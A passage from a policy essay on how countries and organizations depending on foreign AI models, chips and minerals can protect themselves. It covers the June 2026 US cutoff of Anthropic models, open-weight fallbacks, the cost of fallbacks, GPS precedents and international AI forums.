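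Chipmakers could easily afford to pay more for gallium from outside China, but investors fear a price war. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Akimitsu therefore suggests that governments guarantee purchases or set a minimum price. A stockpile would also help, and it would need little space. The world produced about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would take up roughly 150 cubic meters, about the size of a classroom.

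Replacement times vary widely along the chain:

| What a country would need | Likely time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model to match today's best closed one | 4 to 8 months | The lags that testers measured in 2026 |
| Gallium from outside China | 3 to 5 years | Existing plants need only extra equipment, but China still had 99% of production in 2025 |
| Ore from a new mine | 4 to 5 years at a known deposit | Construction time; a decade or more from discovery |
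| Refined graphite or rare earths from outside China | 5 to 10 years | Refineries take longer than mines, and new ones need protection from low prices |
| For China, its own advanced lithography machines | After 2030 | Epoch's forecast |

Akimitsu gives no construction times for refineries, so the gallium and refinery times are rough guesses based on his figures for mines. Substitutes won't always shorten the wait. Manufacturers can make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, for example, but China's share of battery-grade synthetic graphite is 91–94%. The holders of the physical inputs will probably keep most of their power for the rest of this decade, while the developer of a particular model may lose its advantage in less than a year.

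### Does open release spread control or end it?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, defends open-weight models as one of the few ways poorer countries can run and adapt advanced AI without a foreign provider's continuing permission. He argues that if governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and smuggled chips, which are harder for officials to monitor. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that workplace bans are hard to enforce, but it is weak evidence on whether restricting the most dangerous models would fail.

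AISI accepts that open weights have benefits, including that no provider can change or withdraw a model someone already relies on. But for the same reason, no one can recall a dangerous model once it is released, even if users remove its safeguards. Gomes replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models if the developer lets customers train them further. That is true, but the developer can still detect the misuse and close the account.

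The two sides mostly worry about different harms. If the hospital in Toronto ran its own copy of an open-weight model, Ontario could inspect it, test each update and order the hospital to stop using it, and no foreign company could switch it off. But if a criminal abroad used another copy to attack the hospital, neither Ontario nor the developer could do anything to that copy. Open release gives governments more control over AI on their own territory but leaves everyone with less control over attacks from elsewhere, so the case for it is weaker for a model as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro than it was for earlier models.

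Gomes proposes moving control from the model to the chip, using hardware that can prove what it is running and an international body to supervise the system. This might allow wide access while providing some means of stopping misuse. However, millions of chips already in use would have to be replaced or left outside the system, and the United States and China would probably both have to agree.

The open release of models could also slow. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to political decisions. A few Chinese companies publish the best ones, and Beijing has already discussed restricting foreign access. If those companies stopped publishing, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind newer models each month.

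### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the lag between closed and open-weight models on the same tests over several years, including unreleased models. Public testers already see some models early and could publish the lag without revealing much else. If the lag stays at four to eight months, the leaders will stay ahead, but restrictions on any one model will provide only a short delay. If it falls to a few weeks, the delay will do little to help people who need to repair their software before comparable open-weight models appear. A lag of two years would make control over individual models much more useful.

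Researchers could also track the compute needed to match the previous year's best model and the compute available to smaller developers. If the requirement falls faster than their access to chips does, more organizations will be able to train such models. A survey of how companies and governments run AI would be a better guide to the use of open weights than OpenRouter is, because it could include models on private machines.

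For hardware, the key indicator is how many AI chips China makes each year with domestically produced memory. Checks on the location of exported chips could narrow the range of smuggling estimates. For minerals, the most useful evidence would be how many tonnes chipmakers and their suppliers buy from refineries outside China, and whether those refineries can stay in business at the prices they are paid. Announced projects are weak evidence, because cheap Chinese supply has forced such plants to close before.

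## What can those who depend on others' rules rely on?

If a hospital loses access to its AI model today, an open-weight model that matches it six months from now will be of little help. Anyone who depends on foreign models or chips has to decide now how far to trust the companies and governments that control them.

The dependent actor has to trust that a rule is sound, that whoever made it will keep it, and that nobody will later change it to the actor's disadvantage. The hospital in Toronto relies on OpenAI's filters to catch dangerous medical advice, on OpenAI to delete patients' notes when the contract says so, and on GPT-5 staying available in Canada on similar terms. Tests can show whether the filters work, and an audit can show whether OpenAI deletes the notes, but neither can show what a company or a government will decide next year.

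### Why promises are weak

Suppose the hospital spends $5 million fitting a model into its records system and training its staff, and switching to another model would cost about the same. Before it spends the money, it can choose another provider if the first asks for an extra $500,000 a year. Afterward it will probably pay, because five years of the increase would cost only half as much as switching. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The provider gains by changing the terms once the customer has spent money it can't recover, and a sensible customer knows this before signing.

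Reputation restrains companies to some extent, since a provider known for treating its customers badly will attract fewer new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski add that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes cutting off foreign customers unattractive. But a company's fear of losing customers is a poor guarantee if its government can overrule it. In June 2026 the US government decided to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic lost the sales.

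Governments' promises are also weak because the next government may not keep them. The AI Diffusion Rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, but the Trump administration dropped it after four months. The allies did not lose chips as a result, but any that had based a long-term plan on their preferred status would have had to start again.

The US government doesn't rely on AI companies' goodwill either. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. The memorandum also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

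### What the June shutdown proved

Woodward and Rogoyski take the shutdown as proof that access to a frontier model can be revoked, and that customers usually have no contractual remedy. Businesses that bought the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order applied to the models' supplier. Ordinary plans for supplier failure had not covered the case of a healthy supplier that is willing to deliver but forbidden by law to do so.

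The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe went further and called the order a clear "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He had criticized the order because it denied the models to allied cyber defenders but did not cover American criminals. Still, he thinks the US government wanted the models offline for everyone. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, which would have affected Americans too, and seemed content when Anthropic shut them down worldwide.

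Christakis argues that the order named foreigners because export control was the only tool ready to use. The president's emergency economic powers, he writes, require a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly directs production, and no American agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. A rule that covered only foreigners also had a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

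Christakis's argument is persuasive about the first two weeks but fits the last few days less well, because officials put Americans first when they restored access. From June 26, selected American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again, while most foreign organizations could not. That still doesn't show that the government set out to harm Europe.

The two readings mostly answer different questions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe what the US government can do, and Christakis describes what it was probably trying to do. He accepts that the dependence is real. His reading may even be less comforting for an ally, because good relations with Washington offer some protection against a deliberate cutoff but little against one that hits allies by accident.

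Elly Rostoum goes further in a piece for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, calling access to AI a foreign policy lever that Washington can pull "without meaningful recourse". The lack of recourse is hard to dispute, but calling access a lever implies that Washington wants something in exchange, and there is no public evidence that it asked any foreign government for anything in return for Fable.

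William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push customers toward other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. He says this happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among others. He also thinks that loose controls let technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better policy. His column gives no figures for the business American firms lost in those cases, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Woodward and Rogoyski say that even a control that eventually fails can lock a country out for months or years.

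### What governments and companies did next

Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that within days, Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they already do for other interruptions.

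It is harder to find policies that the order caused. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package and Canada's AI strategy both came out shortly before it. They show that governments were already worried about dependence. The order probably strengthened the case for spending money to reduce it.

Some governments sought closer ties with the United States. On June 25 and 26, while Fable was still offline, the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Ten partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. A month later, participants in a Brookings discussion said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. For a country with no alternative, joining a group led by its supplier is a reasonable response to the fear of being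 cut off.

The same participants said several companies were turning to Chinese models, or mixing Chinese and American ones, where American models were less accessible or affordable. Price may explain much of this. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, expects the shutdown to hurt American diplomacy in another way. Washington persuaded many allies to remove Huawei's equipment from their telephone networks, but it will struggle to persuade them to give up Chinese models while American ones "might vanish overnight".

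### The precedent of satellite navigation

Europe built Galileo because the United States, though an ally, could still deny it GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this possibility alone was also enough to make Russia revive its GLONASS system and China build BeiDou. The three projects duplicated GPS and together cost tens of billions of dollars.

The United States later made its promise more believable by announcing in 2007 that the next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that had degraded the civilian signal until 2000. With those satellites, a president would no longer be able to bring the feature back simply by ordering it turned on. But by then Europe was committed to Galileo, and the United States could still jam GPS in a particular region.

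The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, a navigation satellite does the same job for a decade or more, while a frontier model has a better successor within months. Galileo was still useful when it began its first services in 2016, about fourteen years after European governments approved it, but a European frontier model that took that long would not be useful when it arrived. Second, a phone can combine signals from several satellite systems without its owner noticing, whereas switching AI models takes work.

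American assurances about AI are even harder to believe because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the US government runs GPS itself, while private companies own the AI models. These companies answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to Washington. They have borrowed heavily and could fail or change hands. However, a country can download an open-weight model in a day, so a modest fallback costs far less than Galileo, the satellite system Europe had to build as its alternative to GPS.

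### What each safeguard protects

Tran uses "retained option value" to mean the practical alternatives an organization still has after committing to a technology. An alternative counts only if it works technically, contracts allow it, and the organization can switch to it. For example, a ministry that has a second supplier under contract, but no staff who have ever used the second system, has fewer real alternatives than it has on paper.

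| Safeguard | What it protects | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the provider | Price, privacy and notice before the provider changes the service | The provider's home state; the provider, if it accepts the penalty |
| Treaty or agreement with the home state | Consultation, exemptions for allies, published grounds for a cutoff | The home state, at a diplomatic cost |
| Local hosting | Data, and the local courts' access to machines and records | The home state of whoever operates the machines or supplies the model |
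| Second supplier | Service, if one company fails or one model disappears | A state with jurisdiction over both suppliers |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Basic service after a cutoff | Nobody abroad, until the machines wear out; the user's own government |

A contract is the cheapest of these and works well against the hold-up problem, because it can fix the price and the notice period before the customer spends its money. It would have given customers little protection in June, because a court is unlikely to make a company pay for obeying a government order, and many contracts exclude such cases.

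A treaty applies to the government that orders access to a model cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend assurances like those countries negotiate for energy and defense supplies, with published criteria, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. The national security exception that states usually insist on would be the weak point, because a government that cuts off access will nearly always say security required it.

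Local hosting is popular, but it offers limited protection. An Ontario court could seize machines in a data center outside Toronto, but if an American company ran them, the US government could still stop the service, as it could in Abu Dhabi. A second supplier helps only if the same order can't cover both. Using both Anthropic and OpenAI protects an organization against an order like the one in June, which named one company's models, but not against an order covering every American model above a certain ability.

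Falling back on open-weight models is the strongest protection against a foreign order, but it too has become a political issue. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association speaking for 179 founders and companies asked the government to distinguish between a service operated from China and published weights running on American machines. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights as necessary for cyber defense. MacCarthy proposes that distributors such as Hugging Face host foreign models only after the models pass American safety tests. That might be good safety policy, but it would also give Washington influence over the alternative to American models, which strengthens the case for Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to store the weights locally.

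None of the five ensures that a rule is sound. A user who falls back on an open-weight model has more to judge, because no provider watches for misuse or repairs the filters. A hospital that runs its own model needs people who can test it, or a public body that will test it on the hospital's behalf.

### What a fallback is worth

An invented example shows when a fallback pays for itself. Suppose that losing a model for 18 days, as long as the June order lasted, would cost an organization $2 million a day. A fallback costs $3 million a year and prevents 60% of the loss. One cutoff would cost 18 × $2 million, or $36 million, and the fallback would save 60% of that, or $21.6 million. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, the fallback pays when

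*p* × $21.6 million > $3 million, or *p* > 3 ÷ 21.6 ≈ 14%.

So the organization should buy the fallback if it expects such a cutoff more often than about once in seven years. That estimate should include cutoffs from any cause, such as a government order or a provider's bankruptcy.

Whether the fallback pays for itself depends heavily on how long the cutoff lasts and how fast the organization can switch. If the cutoff lasted 90 days, the fallback would pay for itself at a yearly cutoff chance of about 3%. If the cutoff lasted 18 days and staff took nine of them to get the fallback running, it would save only half as much as an immediate switch, and the chance would have to exceed 28%. Practicing the switch can therefore be worth as much as buying a better model.

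Sharing also helps, up to a point. Three organizations that split the $3 million equally would each need a chance of only about 5%. But fire insurance is cheaper to pool, because houses in different towns rarely burn down together, while an order against a model affects all its users on the same day. The shared machines must therefore be able to serve all three organizations at once.

For most customers in June, $2 million a day would have been far too high, since they could use an older Claude model. The figure is more plausible for a bank or a power company that has built its defenses against hackers on one model. Such organizations may want a fallback even when the average loss doesn't justify one, because a single long interruption could ruin them or endanger the public.

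### Who is in the room, and what binds them

A dependent country could also try to influence the rules themselves. It has many meetings to choose from, though none has yet produced a binding rule on access to models:

| Forum | Who takes part | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 163 country delegations in July 2026, with companies and other groups | Nothing; it is for discussion |
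| G20 technology ministers | Large economies, including the United States, China and Russia | Nothing; the principles are flexible and cooperation is voluntary |
| Talks between the United States and China | Two governments | No published commitment on access |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners, 24 signatories in June | Nothing; the declaration is nonbinding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 signatories in July, none of them Western | An agreement to set up the organization, with no clear commitments yet |
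| Manchester Compact, proposed by Britain | G20 members, if they agree | Not yet decided |

The United Nations has the widest membership and probably the least power over AI companies. Its Global Dialogue is a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing practices (United Nations, 2026). More than 3,000 people attended the first session in Geneva, and the next is due in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly has not yet authorized any sessions after that. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments put building their own capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. Philippe Metzger, who heads an international standards body, told Tech Policy Press that consensus had become much harder to reach in "a much more fragmented world".

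In July, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a smaller commission that includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, alongside the leaders of countries such as Rwanda and Togo. There, the president of a country without its own AI industry can at least talk directly to the people who make the decisions. But the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, and it has no power to make a company keep a service running.

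The G20 has fewer members, but they include both countries with frontier developers. India asked it for a global compact on AI at a 2025 summit that President Trump boycotted, Deccan Herald reported. The Trump administration rejects centralized international control of AI. In September 2026, ministers meeting in North Carolina instead adopted the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), asking members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology. China and Russia also supported this American-led framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Sovereignty leaves a dependent state formally as free to write its own rules as a state with leading developers, but the decisions that affect the dependent state most are still made abroad.

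Britain will try for more when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

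Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This gives other countries a say, but it leaves Britain without a dedicated AI law if the talks fail. They may well fail, because Trump rejects global rules of this kind, as *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September.

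The compact would mainly help with the first two kinds of trust. Independent checks could show whether a developer's rules are sound, and incident reports could show whether the developer follows them. But none of the four aims guarantees anyone continued access to a model. The fourth might even justify a cutoff, because the US government said in June that it was keeping dangerous abilities from bad actors.

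The talks between Washington and Beijing matter more in practice, and other countries are not part of them. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November they met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

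A deal between the United States and China could make everyone safer but leave dependent countries with fewer choices. MacCarthy reports that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, partly from fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. If both governments agreed to stop the release of strong open-weight models, these would be harder to get for criminals, but also for a hospital that wanted one as a fallback. Countries outside the talks therefore have a good reason to ask for exemptions before such a deal is finished.

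### What would make an assurance credible

Rostoum wants the US government to say who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. Published answers would let foreign customers estimate their risk and make it embarrassing for officials to ignore their own criteria. But the government could later withdraw those criteria. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive policy, and review by a court or an independent panel would make it harder for officials to stretch the meaning of an emergency.

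A promise is also more believable if the promiser would lose something by breaking it. The United States could agree to compensate allied hospitals and power companies for a cutoff that a panel later found unjustified. Countries that supply something the United States needs could make that supply depend on their own access. The Netherlands, for example, might ask for guaranteed access to models in return for cooperation on ASML's exports. Kenya has much less to offer on its own and would probably have to bargain as part of a group.

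The most convincing assurance would be for the home state to give up some of its ability to break the promise, as the United States did with the new GPS satellites. For AI, this could mean keeping a copy of a model in an allied country, on machines that only the ally's staff operate. American officials would have serious grounds to refuse, because more copies give thieves more places to steal the weights from, and Washington could not switch off the ally's copy if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

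A guaranteed notice period would be a smaller commitment for home states. A home state could promise that hospitals, utilities and cyber defenders in allied countries can keep using a model for 30 days after an order to withdraw it, unless an independent panel confirms an immediate danger. In the earlier example, 30 days would be enough to start the fallback and test it before losing access to the model. Officials could still stop a model that was about to cause a disaster, but they would first have to show the panel their evidence, which they did not have to do in June.
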